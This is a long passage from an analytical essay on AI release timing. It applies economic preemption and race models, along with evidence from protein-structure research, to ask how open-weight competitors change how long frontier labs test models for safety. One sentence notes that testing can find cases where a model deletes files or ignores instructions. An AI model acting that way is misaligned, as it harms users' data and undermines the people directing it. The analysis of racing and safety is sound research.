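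Being first has attracted individual users but hasn't kept them from using competing assistants. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed users of AI assistants and found that ChatGPT still had the most users, which the study links to its early start. But 82.4% of active users had at least two assistants, and 52.9% had at least three. Of the 21 people who had switched to Gemini as their main assistant, 18 had come from ChatGPT. The sample was small and unusually interested in technology, so other users may be more loyal.

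ChatGPT's early start is a poor guide to the lasting advantage a lab gains by releasing its next model first. OpenAI introduced most people to a new kind of product, whereas a lab that releases its next model a month before an open equivalent mostly offers an improvement to people who already have an assistant. The lab's existing customers face the same switching costs whether or not it releases first. The advantage therefore comes only from customers who choose the lab because no equivalent is available yet and stay after one appears.

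Usage data may also be part of the prize. Conversations and corrections from customers help a lab improve its next model, and Taboga notes that competitors cannot buy them. But a lab collects data for as long as people use its model, so a lab that delays release by a month mostly loses a month's data. The value of that data is already part of the monthly earnings *m* and *c*. Data add to the prize only if the earliest data give a lasting advantage. That advantage may not last, because an open developer can recover some of the data's value through distillation, though Taboga considers it an open question how much.

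Labs also need money, and investors may reward whichever lab is ahead. Before Anthropic's stock-market listing, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted that analysts could call the company slow and too safe if OpenAI released a stronger model first. That example involves a rival whose model is closed, and nobody has shown that investors punish a lab in the same way for releasing a model after an open one.

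Investors can also punish a lab for testing too little. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst lists legal liability, tighter regulation and damaged trust among the financial consequences of a safety failure. Anthropic also didn't need money urgently enough for one month to matter much. By Mowshowitz's account, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it in October 2026. A month's delay could matter much more to a smaller lab that must raise money every few months.

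Of the losses a delay might cause, the loss of talent has the least evidence. Taboga's list of the incumbents' advantages does not include talent. Researchers may well prefer to work at a leading lab, but the lab's own staff know how good an unreleased model is, so releasing it a month later seems unlikely to make many of them leave.

Being first is also worth less if another lab soon takes the lead. Axios describes OpenAI as apparently unstoppable until autumn 2025, then Google as the lab to beat, and Anthropic as dominant by the following spring. The OECD finds that labs have repeatedly contested the technological lead, though it still counts first-mover advantages among the lasting risks to competition.

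An established lab, then, probably gains only modestly from releasing any one model before an open equivalent appears. These sources are not enough to tell whether that gain exceeds 2.7 months of the model's revenue. It is more likely to exceed that amount when a model opens up a new kind of product, as ChatGPT did, or when large customers are about to sign long contracts.

### Harm that would happen anyway

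Open replication can change how much harm the lab counts, as well as how much it earns. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes a private lab as maximising its profit minus the share of harm that it takes into account. That share may be small, because a lab cannot pay out more than it owns. Insurance might not fill the gap. According to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus warns that even all insurers together might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If the total harm in the illustration were four times what the lab bears, the best test for society would last 6.0 months instead of 3.2, counting lost revenue as the only cost of waiting.

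Some labs have a duty to consider more than their own losses. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' interests with those of the people its conduct affects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But a lab that cares about the public may also reason that criminals will soon be able to use an open equivalent, so most of the harm will happen whatever the lab does. If it therefore counts only half the harm, and everything else is as in the case without replication, it stops testing when 25 · exp(−0.5*T*) equals 10, after about 1.8 months. Each further halving would shorten testing by another 1.4 months.

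This discounted-harm argument holds even without a first-mover prize and can reverse the earlier result. With independent replication and no prize, the lab tests for 4.0 months if it counts all the harm, but for about 2.3 months if it counts half. Adding the prize of 50 reduces the testing time to about 20 days.

The reasoning rests on a respectable idea, marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds to what would have happened without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, and allowed comparisons with hypothetical situations as well as the present one. Tse and colleagues agree that a release adds little risk if it only offers capabilities people can already get cheaply elsewhere, but they call for the most intensive testing of open models that are more capable than the best closed ones. A frontier lab's new model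 has no equivalent on the day it comes out, so the lab has to compare it with a model that does not exist yet.

That makes the discount depend on a forecast. Suppose the harm would be spread evenly over the year after release. If an equally capable open model arrives after six months, half the harm might have happened anyway, and the lab's 1.8 months would be right by its own reasoning. If the open model arrives after nine months, only a quarter would have happened anyway, and the lab should test for 2.6 months. The lab should also test for 2.6 months if the open model arrives after six months but can do only half as much damage. Weaker open models are common. For instance, Kimi K3 ranked near the frontier on general benchmarks but never achieved the most serious kind of browser exploit in the AISI and CAISI tests.

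Even a few months can matter when defence is slow. Anthropic worries that capable models could help attackers turn viruses into weapons quickly, while defences would take years to build. If an attacker gets that help five months earlier, defenders have five months less to prepare, so the attack could do more harm.

The discount also depends on who would misuse the model. Commey's calculation assumes that a group of attackers finds a substitute at random, at an average rate *λ*. The chance that the group still has no substitute after time *t* is exp(−*λt*), which is also the share of the model's usefulness that the release can be expected to add. Commey uses an illustrative rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers, which leaves 39% after one year. Opportunistic attackers would hardly look for a substitute, so the release gives them nearly the full benefit.

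Commey studies the release of weights, but the same point applies to anyone who can get past a closed model's filters. They may also lack the hardware to run an open equivalent. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, though a casual attacker could pay a hosting service instead.

If the open developer has to copy the lab's model, the argument fails altogether. The open equivalent would not have existed without the lab's release, so the lab cannot subtract the harm done with the open model from the harm done with its own. If anything, the lab should add the two together.

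The argument also fails when several labs use it. Suppose two labs have equally dangerous models and each counts only half the harm because of the other lab's model. Both test for 1.8 months instead of 3.2, and the expected harm left in each model doubles from 20 to 40. If five labs each count a fifth, the calculated testing time falls to zero. An open developer can make the same argument by pointing to closed models with the same abilities that are already available, while the closed labs point to the open model that is coming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of a similar problem with successive open releases, where each adds a seemingly acceptable amount of risk but the total becomes substantial.

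It is harder for a lab to discount its own losses this way. If a faulty model leaks customers' data, they can blame the lab that sold it to them, even if an open model would have had the same fault. The discount therefore applies mainly to harm that the lab considers because it cares about the public. A lab that cares only about lawsuits and its reputation has less reason to apply the discount, except where an open equivalent makes it harder to prove whose model an attacker used.

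## Why might a lab release earlier than it wants to?

The lab in the previous illustration had no closed rival that could beat it to market. When two labs are close, each may want to wait but fear that the other will release first. Economists call this a preemption game. Both labs can then test for much less time than either wants, even if both know exactly how much worse off an early release will leave them.

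### How each lab undercuts the other

The standard model is in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985). Two identical firms can adopt a new technology whose cost falls over time, quickly at first and then more slowly. The firm that adopts first, the leader, earns extra profit until the other firm, the follower, adopts too. Adopting first raises a firm's profit by more than adopting second does. Each firm sees immediately when the other adopts, and neither can commit to a date in advance.

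For an AI lab, the falling cost can stand for the harm it expects from a model, which falls as testing continues. In this example with invented numbers, two labs finish equally good models on the same day. The lab that releases first, after *t* months of testing, gets

60 − 5*t* − 100 · exp(−*t*/2).

Releasing first is worth 60, each month of waiting subtracts 5, and the last term is the expected harm. Testing reduces harm at the same rate as in the previous illustration, but each month of waiting subtracts half as much. The lab that releases second gets 10, no matter when the first lab releases. This simplifies the original model, in which the second lab does better the later the first one releases.

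| Months of testing before the first release | Expected harm left | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | −6 | 10 |
| 1.8 | 41 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 22 | 23 | 10 |
| 4 | 14 | 26 | 10 |
| 4.6 | 10 | 27 | 10 |

A lab that was sure of being first would test for 4.6 months and get a payoff of 27. Suppose lab A plans to do that. If lab B releases after A, B gets 10. If B releases a few days before A, it gets almost 27, because a few days of testing make little difference by then. A can work this out too, so it plans to release a few days before B. The same reasoning applies at three months, when being first is still worth 23, and at two months, when it is worth 13.

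The labs stop undercutting each other at about 1.8 months, when the payoffs from releasing first and second are equal. Any earlier, a lab would do better to let the other release its poorly tested model and accept the payoff of 10 for releasing second. So one lab releases at 1.8 months, with 41 units of expected harm left instead of 10. Because the labs are identical, each is equally likely to release first.

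The leader now gets 10, the same as the follower. Fudenberg and Tirole call this rent equalization, where "rent" means the extra profit from being first. Neither lab gets the 17 units that the leader has given up, because they are lost to the extra harm from racing to release a less tested model. If the labs could toss a coin for first place and keep to the result, each would expect 18.5 instead of 10.

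The result depends on firms being unable to commit to their adoption dates in advance. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, contrasts it with an earlier model by Jennifer Reinganum, in which firms commit to their dates at the start. In that model, the leader adopts on the date that is most profitable for it and keeps its extra profit. The result also depends on the number of firms, since Fudenberg and Tirole found that the threat of preemption equalizes profits between two firms, but not necessarily among three or more.

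### The gap between first and second place

The date when the leader's and follower's payoffs cross depends on how much better it is to be first than second. If the follower gets 0 instead of 10, each lab tries to release before the other until the date falls to about 1.2 months, and the expected remaining harm rises to 54. But if open replication takes 10 from both labs, their payoffs still cross at 1.8 months, where both are now 0, so the labs earn less but test for just as long.

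The release date changes if open replication reduces the value of one position more than the other. If only the leader loses 10, the first release comes after about 2.6 months, because labs have less to gain from being first. If only the follower loses 10, it comes after 1.2 months.

Which of these is more realistic depends largely on how easily customers can switch. If the leader signs up large companies before the open equivalent appears, and leaving is expensive for them, the leader is fairly safe, while the follower has to find customers who could have a similar model for free. Open replication then widens the gap between leader and follower, and the labs test for less time. If customers can switch easily, the leader loses its advantage as soon as the open model arrives. The follower never had that advantage, so it loses less, the gap narrows, and the labs test for longer.

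Anyone who predicts that open models will shorten testing in a race between closed labs has to show that those models hurt the lab that releases second more than the lab that releases first.

### When both labs can wait

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that the race need not happen if the gain from moving first is small enough. Both firms can then adopt late and together, on the date that is best for them jointly.

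*Reputations in the adoption of a new technology* (Hendricks, 1992) explains when competing firms will wait and adopt a technology together. From some date onward, a follower would adopt as soon as the leader did, so a firm can have the market to itself only by adopting before that date. Late joint adoption is an equilibrium if each firm earns more from it than from the best of those earlier moves. This is likely when the follower would respond soon after an early move.

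In the example, if a lab that has tested for three months would respond to a rival's release by releasing immediately, a lab can have time alone on the market only by releasing before month 3, and releasing that early is worth at most 23. If a joint release is also worth almost as much as going first, 57 instead of 60, and both labs wait 4.6 months, each gets 57 − 23 − 10 = 24, and neither gains by releasing sooner.

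This condition may sometimes hold between the largest closed labs. Astra came out only two days after Fable 5.1, and such a short time alone on the market is probably worth little. But neither lab can be sure in advance that the other is ready to respond. Racing to release early also remains an equilibrium in this case, so each lab will wait only if it expects the other to wait. Fudenberg and Tirole give several reasons why firms would settle on the late date, which both prefer.

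Hendricks shows that firms may be able to wait even when the gain from moving first is large. In this version of the model, a firm is either an "innovator", which can move first, or an "imitator", which can only follow. Each firm knows its own type but not its rival's. If a firm lets the preemption date pass without moving, its rival starts to suspect the firm is an imitator and feels less need to hurry. An innovator can therefore gain by behaving like an imitator for a while.

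Let *T* be the time between the preemption date and the leader's best date, and *q* the probability that the rival is an imitator. Let the leader's payoff rise by *a* a month over that period and the follower's by *b*. Both innovators then hold back for at least

*T* · *q*^((*a* − *b*)/*a*).

After that, each moves at a random time. A small chance that the rival is an imitator can make both wait a long time, but only if the follower also benefits from the leader's patience. If the follower's payoff rises four-fifths as fast as the leader's, a 1% chance makes both wait through 40% of the period. If the follower's payoff does not rise at all, as in the example with two labs, the same chance makes them wait through only 1% of the period.

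Experiments support the idea that people don't undercut each other all the way. Hendricks cites McKelvey and Palfrey's experiments on the centipede game, in which two players take turns to either end the game or let the stakes grow. Standard theory predicts that the first player ends it immediately, but this happened in only 37 of 662 games. The results fitted a model in which players believed there was a small chance that their opponent would never end the game. Labs have far more money at stake than those players did, and more time to think, so their behaviour may be closer to the theory.

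The evidence from real firms is thin. Hoppe reports a study by Genesove of American daily newspapers that could adopt offset printing presses between 1964 and 1967. Where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new press than a paper that still had a rival. That fits preemption, although a town that has just lost a newspaper may also be a poor place to invest. Hoppe also reports a study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain, which found little sign that the order of adoption mattered.

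### Waiting for a better product

In the cases so far, the second lab releases the same model as the first. In *Better Late Than Early*, Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993) instead model a product that keeps improving until the firm releases it. One firm can then release a weaker product early and have the market to itself for a time, while the other keeps developing and releases a better one later.

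Dutta and colleagues compare the date at which the leader's and follower's payoffs cross with the date the leader would choose if nobody could preempt it. If the payoffs cross first, the firms race as before. If they cross later, the leader has no reason to hurry, because its rival would still rather wait on the leader's best date. In this second case, which the paper calls a maturation equilibrium, the leader enters at its best date and keeps all its temporary monopoly profit, but the later entrant earns more over its lifetime.

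The two-lab example changes in the same way if the follower gets 30 instead of 10. Being first is then never worth more than 27, so neither lab wants to preempt the other. One can release after 4.6 months, and the other can release something better later. This is close to a waiting game, in which each player gains by letting another move first.

How often this happens is less clear. In an example by Dutta and colleagues, firms avoid the race if customers differ enough in how much they value quality, because a cheap product and a good one can then coexist. But Hoppe reports later work with Lehmann-Grube which found that a game of this kind is always a race when quality improves over time at no cost, and becomes a waiting game only when development is expensive enough.

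Frontier AI development is expensive. But in that model a firm stops paying for development once it enters the market, whereas an AI lab goes on to develop its next AI system. Releasing early doesn't save the lab the cost of research, so the result may not apply to AI labs.

A lab may have a good commercial reason to delay a release for quality but not for safety. Another month of training can make a model noticeably better for customers, while another month of testing for dangerous capabilities may change nothing they can see. Stronger safeguards may even annoy them by making the model refuse more requests. Quality and safety overlap when testing also makes a model more reliable, for example by finding cases in which it deletes files or ignores instructions.

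Firms can also wait to learn from another firm's launch. Hoppe describes a model in which nobody knows whether a new technology is profitable until the first firm adopts it. The firms race if success is likely, but if it is unlikely enough, each prefers to let the other adopt first. Near the point where they switch from racing to waiting, slightly worse odds of success can leave both firms better off by ending the race. A lab could learn from a rival's release whether customers want a new kind of product, or how criminals try to misuse it. It would learn less about its own model's faults, which may differ from the rival's.

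Later entrants have historically done better than the race model suggests. Golder and Tellis, cited by Hoppe, studied 50 markets and found that later entrants did better on average than pioneers, almost half of which failed. Earlier studies had overstated the advantage of being first because they left out pioneers that no longer existed. A lab that expects a large advantage from releasing first may be making the same mistake.

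### Hidden rivals

Labs usually don't know how far a rival has got with an unreleased model. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) studies two players whose projects improve in random jumps that only their owners can see. Each player decides when to stop and collect the value of its project, and the first to stop has an advantage.

In the game's equilibrium, a player stops once its project is good enough, but that standard falls over time because the longer a rival stays silent, the more likely it seems to move soon. A lab in this position would release a model in month 6 that it would have kept improving in month 2, even if it had heard nothing new.

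Secrecy still lengthens the game overall. When both players can see each other's progress, each knows when the other is about to stop and stops just before, so the undercutting starts again. When progress is hidden, the rival may be far from ready, so waiting is worth the risk. But if each player's progress affects only its own payoff, both still stop sooner than they would as a team sharing information and profits.

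Openness about unreleased models helps outsiders prepare for them, but it can also intensify a race by showing each lab how close the other is. Leaks and rumours would have the same effect. An agreement to share test results would avoid this problem if it also committed the labs to release dates, or if they shared the results only with a regulator.

*Potential Competition in Preemption Games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2010) models a race in which a player doesn't even know whether it has a rival. Each player gets its idea at a random, secret time and learns about the other only when the other moves. The player that moves second gets nothing.

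The dates below come from applying their solution to the leader's payoff from the example, with second place earning nothing. A lab releases at some point within the range if it has its model early, and immediately if it gets its model later than that.

| When the lab expects a rival to have a matching model | When the lab releases |
|---|---|
| Never | 4.6 months |
| After 10 months on average | 2.4 to 3.8 months |
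| After 5 months on average | 2.0 to 3.3 months |
| After 1 month on average | 1.3 to 2.0 months |
| From the start | 1.2 months |

Each range ends when the risk of a rival getting its model in the next month equals the percentage by which another month would raise the leader's payoff. With an average wait of five months, that risk is 20% a month, and the leader's payoff grows more slowly than that after 3.3 months.

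These dates count from a common starting point, not from the day each lab finishes training. This generously assumes that a lab with a late start benefits from everything learned by then about testing such models. But the dates show how much the mere possibility of a rival can matter. A lab that expects competition in ten months on average still gives up at least 0.8 months of testing, although in most cases no rival would have beaten it in that time.

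### How an open developer fits in

The race requires two players who both want to be first and respond to each other's plans, so a lab is not in one with an open developer that publishes on its own schedule.

Suppose a lab has no closed rival, but knows that an independent open developer will publish an equivalent model in month 4. With the payoffs from the example, the lab releases just before then and gets 26. The open developer doesn't move its own date forward in response, so the undercutting ends after one step. The lab loses about 0.6 months of testing, compared with 2.8 months in the race against a closed rival. If the open model is due in month 3, the lab loses 1.6 months. If the open model is due after six weeks, the lab would get only 5 by rushing out a barely tested model first, so it does better to finish its tests, release second and get 10.

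Other open developers do want to be first, perhaps for the reputation, the recruits or the widest possible use of their model. Some, including Z.ai and Moonshot, also sell access to their models, which gives them a commercial reason. An open developer may also bear less of the harm from a faulty model, because most people use the model through services run by others.

Suppose such a developer gets the same 60 for being first but counts only half the harm. It would rather release first than second at almost any date. Without a rival, it would test for 3.2 months, but it knows the closed lab will try to release first at any time after 1.8 months, so it publishes just before then. Once the closed lab has lost first place, it can test for as long as it likes, so a less careful rival does not push the closed lab's testing below 1.8 months.

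That is reassuring about the closed lab's testing, but the world may be no safer, because the first model available is now an open one that has had little testing. The result also depends on second place still being worth 10. If the open model is free and takes most of the market, second place may be worth close to nothing, and the closed lab will compete for first place again, cutting its testing back to 1.2 months.

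An open developer that depends on distillation is an imitator in Hendricks's sense. If it is the lab's only competitor, the lab has nothing to preempt and tests for at least the full 4.6 months.

In a model by Hoppe, a firm with a competitor may wait to adopt a new technology when a monopolist would already have adopted it, even in a market that favours the first mover. The firm waits for the same reason that the lab tested longer in the single-lab calculation without a prize.

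### What happened when scientists raced

Nobody has run an experiment on how competition affects the testing of frontier models. The closest causal evidence comes from academic science, where researchers also decide how long to work on something that a rival may publish first. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models this as a preemption game in which researchers have breakthroughs in private and then choose how long to let their ideas mature before publishing. In the model, making researchers better at finding ideas and making them better at developing ideas have contrasting effects on the quality of what they publish.

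Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, built on this model and tested it in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In their version, a project has a potential *P*, and a scientist who works on it for *m* months achieves a share *Q*(*m*) of that potential. The expected reward is

exp(−*rm*) · *P* · *Q*(*m*) · [*π* · *θ*₁ + (1 − *π*) · *θ*₂],

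where *r* is the rate at which the scientist discounts later rewards, *π* is the chance of finishing first, and *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the shares of credit for first and second place. Scientists spend less time on a project when the gap between those shares is larger, when a rival is more likely to be working on it, and when rivals tend to start at about the same time. Promising projects attract more rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will do their most important work in the greatest hurry.

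Researchers can check this with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. It records when scientists collected their X-ray data and when they deposited the finished structure. It also scores each structure on how detailed the data are, how well the proposed shape fits them and how many physically implausible angles it contains. Hill and Stein combined the three scores into one index of quality. They estimated each protein's potential by predicting how often others would cite its structure, based on what scientists knew in advance, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it.

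Their sample had 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. Scientists working on the high-potential proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race with another team, an increase of about 60%. They finished about two and a half months sooner, or 11% faster, but their structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, a large difference.

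Important proteins might be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein controlled for the size and complexity of the molecules. This reduced the effect on quality by only about 10%. When they compared projects led by the same scientist, the difference in quality shrank to about half a standard deviation but remained clear, while the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

Hill and Stein's best check comes from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose task is to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups care less about being first, and only 19% of their structures ever appeared in a paper, compared with 83% for other scientists. If work on important proteins were worse only because those proteins are harder to map, these groups should show the same drop in quality. Their drop was smaller, and they spent slightly more time on important proteins than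 on others. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment across several fields, in which researchers they led to expect more competition said they would work faster and make fewer quality checks.

The structural-genomics groups are also a useful comparison for open developers. They cared less about winning, yet they deposited their structures more than a year sooner on average, partly because they did not wait to write a paper. An open developer with little interest in beating a frontier lab can still release early and end the lab's lead.

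The most relevant result for AI labs may be that an 11% reduction in working time went with a large fall in quality. This may be partly because the archive's dates leave out the months spent growing protein crystals, when scientists may also have cut corners. A lab's tests could similarly become less thorough without this being apparent from its release dates.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams in this field who were beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals. Scientists expected to lose 59%, according to a Kellogg Insight article quoted by iSchools. People choose their dates by the reward they expect, so a lab that overestimates the loss from coming second will test too little even by its own standards. In the example, a lab that wrongly expects 0 for second place is willing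 to release at 1.2 months instead of 1.8.

The analogy has limits. Science formally credits whoever publishes first, while an AI lab's customers can use several models and switch later. The scientists in these races were also rivals of the same kind, competing for the same reward, so the study fits two closed labs better than a closed lab and an open developer. Finally, a lab bears some of the harm its model causes, which should make it more careful than a scientist, who is rarely sued for publishing a poor structure.

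Other differences make the results more worrying for AI. Scientists rushed even though the archive publicly scores every structure. Outsiders have no comparable score for a lab's safety tests, so a lab that cuts them risks less embarrassment. Later teams also recovered most of the quality lost to rushing, though Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. A closed lab can likewise fix much of what it missed, but it can't undo the harm that people have already done with the model.

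## Does a developer that is always behind reduce the leader's safety effort?

A closed rival can hurry a lab by threatening to take the lead. Open developers seldom pose that threat, because their models have trailed the best closed ones by months. Theorists disagree about whether a rival that stays behind still affects the leader's safety effort. In some theoretical models, the leader gives up safety to stay ahead, while in others the follower drops out and the leader slows down.

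### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

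A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds. The enmity between teams, *e*, runs from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the cut gains it *εse*/*μ*. But the cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, which costs it *ε* in the cases where it would have won anyway, or *ε*/*n* on average. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

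*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

With *μ* = *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.50 when there are two teams and 0.33 when there are three. A team gains as much from reducing safety with two rivals as with one. But with two rivals it wins less often, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

The formula assumes that every team is equally likely to be ahead, so an open developer that is always behind probably should not be counted as a third team in this calculation. The case in which teams know their positions is more realistic.

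### When the leader knows its lead

Let *Δ* be the leader's advantage in capability over the second-placed team. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing slightly less than *s* − *Δ*. Overtaking is then worth *s* − *Δ* to the second team, and accepting defeat is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader is secure as long as the second team does no better by overtaking, so the most safety it can afford is

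*s* = *Δ*/*e*,

again up to a maximum of 1.

With *e* = 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. If the lead halves to 0.15, safety falls to 0.3 and the probability of disaster rises from 40% to 70%, even though the second team loses in both cases. This is the strongest theoretical support for the idea that a developer can reduce a lab's safety effort without ever beating it.

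In this formula, though, the second-placed team is the only rival that affects the leader's safety. Claude Fable 5.1 had a closed rival within two days of its release, but no open equivalent for about two months. The closed rival was therefore in second place, so under the formula the open developer would not have changed the leader's safety.

The formula uses the follower's enmity because the follower must decide whether overtaking is worth the danger. An open developer that mainly wants good AI to be widely available may not mind much who builds it first. If its *e* is 0.1, a lead of 0.15 is enough for complete safety. A developer that sells access to its open model and competes for the leader's customers probably has a higher *e*.

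This equilibrium also doesn't match the release record. In the equilibrium, the follower has to keep its score level with the leader's, because otherwise the leader could add some safety and still win. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis that builds on the model, makes this explicit by letting the teams tie and awarding the tie to the leader. But labs have often released models months before an open equivalent appeared. If an independent open equivalent would have come four months after a lab's release, the lab could have tested for almost four months longer and still come first. It may have had other reasons to hurry, such as lost revenue or a closed rival, but fear of being overtaken by an open developer explains little of its hurry unless it badly misjudged how close that developer was.

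### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take the most care when they know the least. The table applies their formulas to a race with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 53% |

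A small cut in safety changes the winner only when two teams are almost level. A team that doesn't know how close the race is must choose one level of safety for all races, and in most of them a small cut would gain it nothing. A team that knows its rival is just behind can cut safety exactly when doing so would help it win. Teams with a large lead cannot offset these cuts, because they cannot be more than completely safe.

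Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut safety in this case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

Open weights give a lab good information about the best open model released so far, but not about the next one. By this reasoning, a lab that can see an open developer close behind may take less care than a lab that has to guess how close its competitor is.

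*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a different conclusion, that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. The two firms in its model can change speed at any time and respond when they see each other speed up. This lets them keep to a safe pace without a formal agreement, because a firm that breaks away soon faces a race. If new AI models stay hidden for longer before deployment, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level only once, so they can use information to decide when to cut safety but cannot use it to reward a careful rival.

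### Followers that drop out

Economists studied races between firms, mostly for patents, long before anyone applied this work to AI. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues asked when a firm that is behind will keep competing. In their simplest case, two firms pay for research each month, and a firm's chance of a discovery grows with its experience. The patent is valuable enough for one firm to profit from pursuing it alone, but not for both to profit if neither drops out.

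Even a tiny head start then decides the race. The firm with more experience will be the first to reach the point where it expects a profit from continuing, whatever its rival does. The other firm can foresee that it would have to quit at that point, so it saves its money by dropping out at the beginning, which leaves the leader without a competitor.

A follower will stay in the race only if it has some chance of leapfrogging, which means becoming the favourite rather than winning by luck while still behind. One way to leapfrog is through a breakthrough. If research has two stages, a follower that completes the first stage early can move ahead, and the former leader may then quit.

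In another version of the race, a follower can catch up in secret because each firm sees its rival's choice only afterwards. In each period, a firm can do nothing, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. Firms that are level both take two steps if the finish is near enough. A firm that is two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader continues at one step per period.

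A follower one step behind can make the leader hurry even when the follower will probably quit, especially if the patent is valuable. Suppose the patent is worth 20, taking one step costs 1 and taking two at once costs 3, and the leader has three steps left while the follower has four. The follower gives up with probability 8/9, but the leader still hurries with probability 4/7, because the follower would try to catch up if it could count on a slow leader. If the patent is worth 26, the leader hurries with probability 7/10.

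The lead a developer needs before it can relax depends on how much a follower can gain unseen. If an open developer can hide three months of work and move twice as fast as a leader that is taking its time, it can make up three months before the leader notices. The leader could then relax with a five-month lead but not with a two-month one. An open developer that relies on distillation cannot overtake the leader, but an independent one might do so with a better training method.

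These patent races don't include the risk of something going wrong in the way an AI model can, so the leader's slower pace saves money but doesn't necessarily improve safety. A lab with a secure lead might use the extra time for testing, or it might just spend less money.

Fudenberg and colleagues also mention a patent that will lose its value on a known date, when a substitute reaches the market. Any follower that competes for it eventually gives up if it hasn't succeeded. Similarly, expecting an open equivalent could persuade the second-placed closed lab that catching up is no longer worthwhile, and the leader would then lose the rival that was putting the most pressure on it.

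### Races in which nobody is behind

Followers drop out of these races because past research improves a firm's chance of a breakthrough. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, and Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation with the same title, studied races without memory, in which past research has no such effect. No firm in those races can fall behind, so none has that reason to quit, and every active rival could win at any time.

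In Lee and Wilde's version, a firm pays for research for as long as the race lasts. Let *x* be its monthly spending, *h*(*x*) its monthly rate of success, *a* the combined rate of its rivals, *V* the prize and *r* the discount rate. Leaving out any fixed cost, its expected payoff is

(*h*(*x*) · *V* − *x*) / (*r* + *a* + *h*(*x*)).

If *V* = 100, *r* = 0.05 and *h*(*x*) = 0.1 · √*x*, the firm does best by spending 3.2 a month when it has no rivals. With one rival that succeeds at a rate of 0.2 a month, it does best by spending 9.5. The firm can spend less without rivals because the prize will still be available next month.

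How competition affects a firm's research spending depends on when the firm commits the money. In Loury's model, firms commit their whole research budget at the start, and each spends less when it has more competitors, although the first breakthrough still tends to come sooner.

An open developer that could match the frontier at any moment, even if it recently seemed far behind, would be a rival of this kind. In the single-lab calculation, such a rival shortened testing only if the first-mover prize was large enough, and in a patent race that prize is the whole reward.

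### Losing customers without losing the race

An open developer some months behind does not fit any of these races well. It is clearly behind, but it doesn't drop out, because it can earn money and a reputation from a second-best model. It can also hurt the leader without winning, because a free model that is good enough for many tasks takes revenue from a better one.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models competition between two firms. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, while the risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. If its rival has stopped, the leader keeps developing as long as the percentage increase in its profit from another advance exceeds the added risk of disaster.

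In the main example, firms' market shares depend on the gap between their technologies. If the shares follow a logit formula, another advance raises the leader's profit by *κ* times the rival's market share, where *κ* measures how strongly customers respond to a lead. A leader with 60% of the market therefore accepts more risk to pull further ahead than a leader with 90%, because it has more customers left to win.

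A rough value for *κ* comes from Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, who uses the same kind of formula for a lab's chance of winning commercial leadership. With Gan's value of 0.075 a month, a leader facing one follower would be in this position:

| Follower's lag | Leader's chance of the prize | Increase in that chance from another month's lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3.8% |
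| 5 months | 59% | 3.1% |
| 12 months | 71% | 2.2% |
| 24 months | 86% | 1.1% |

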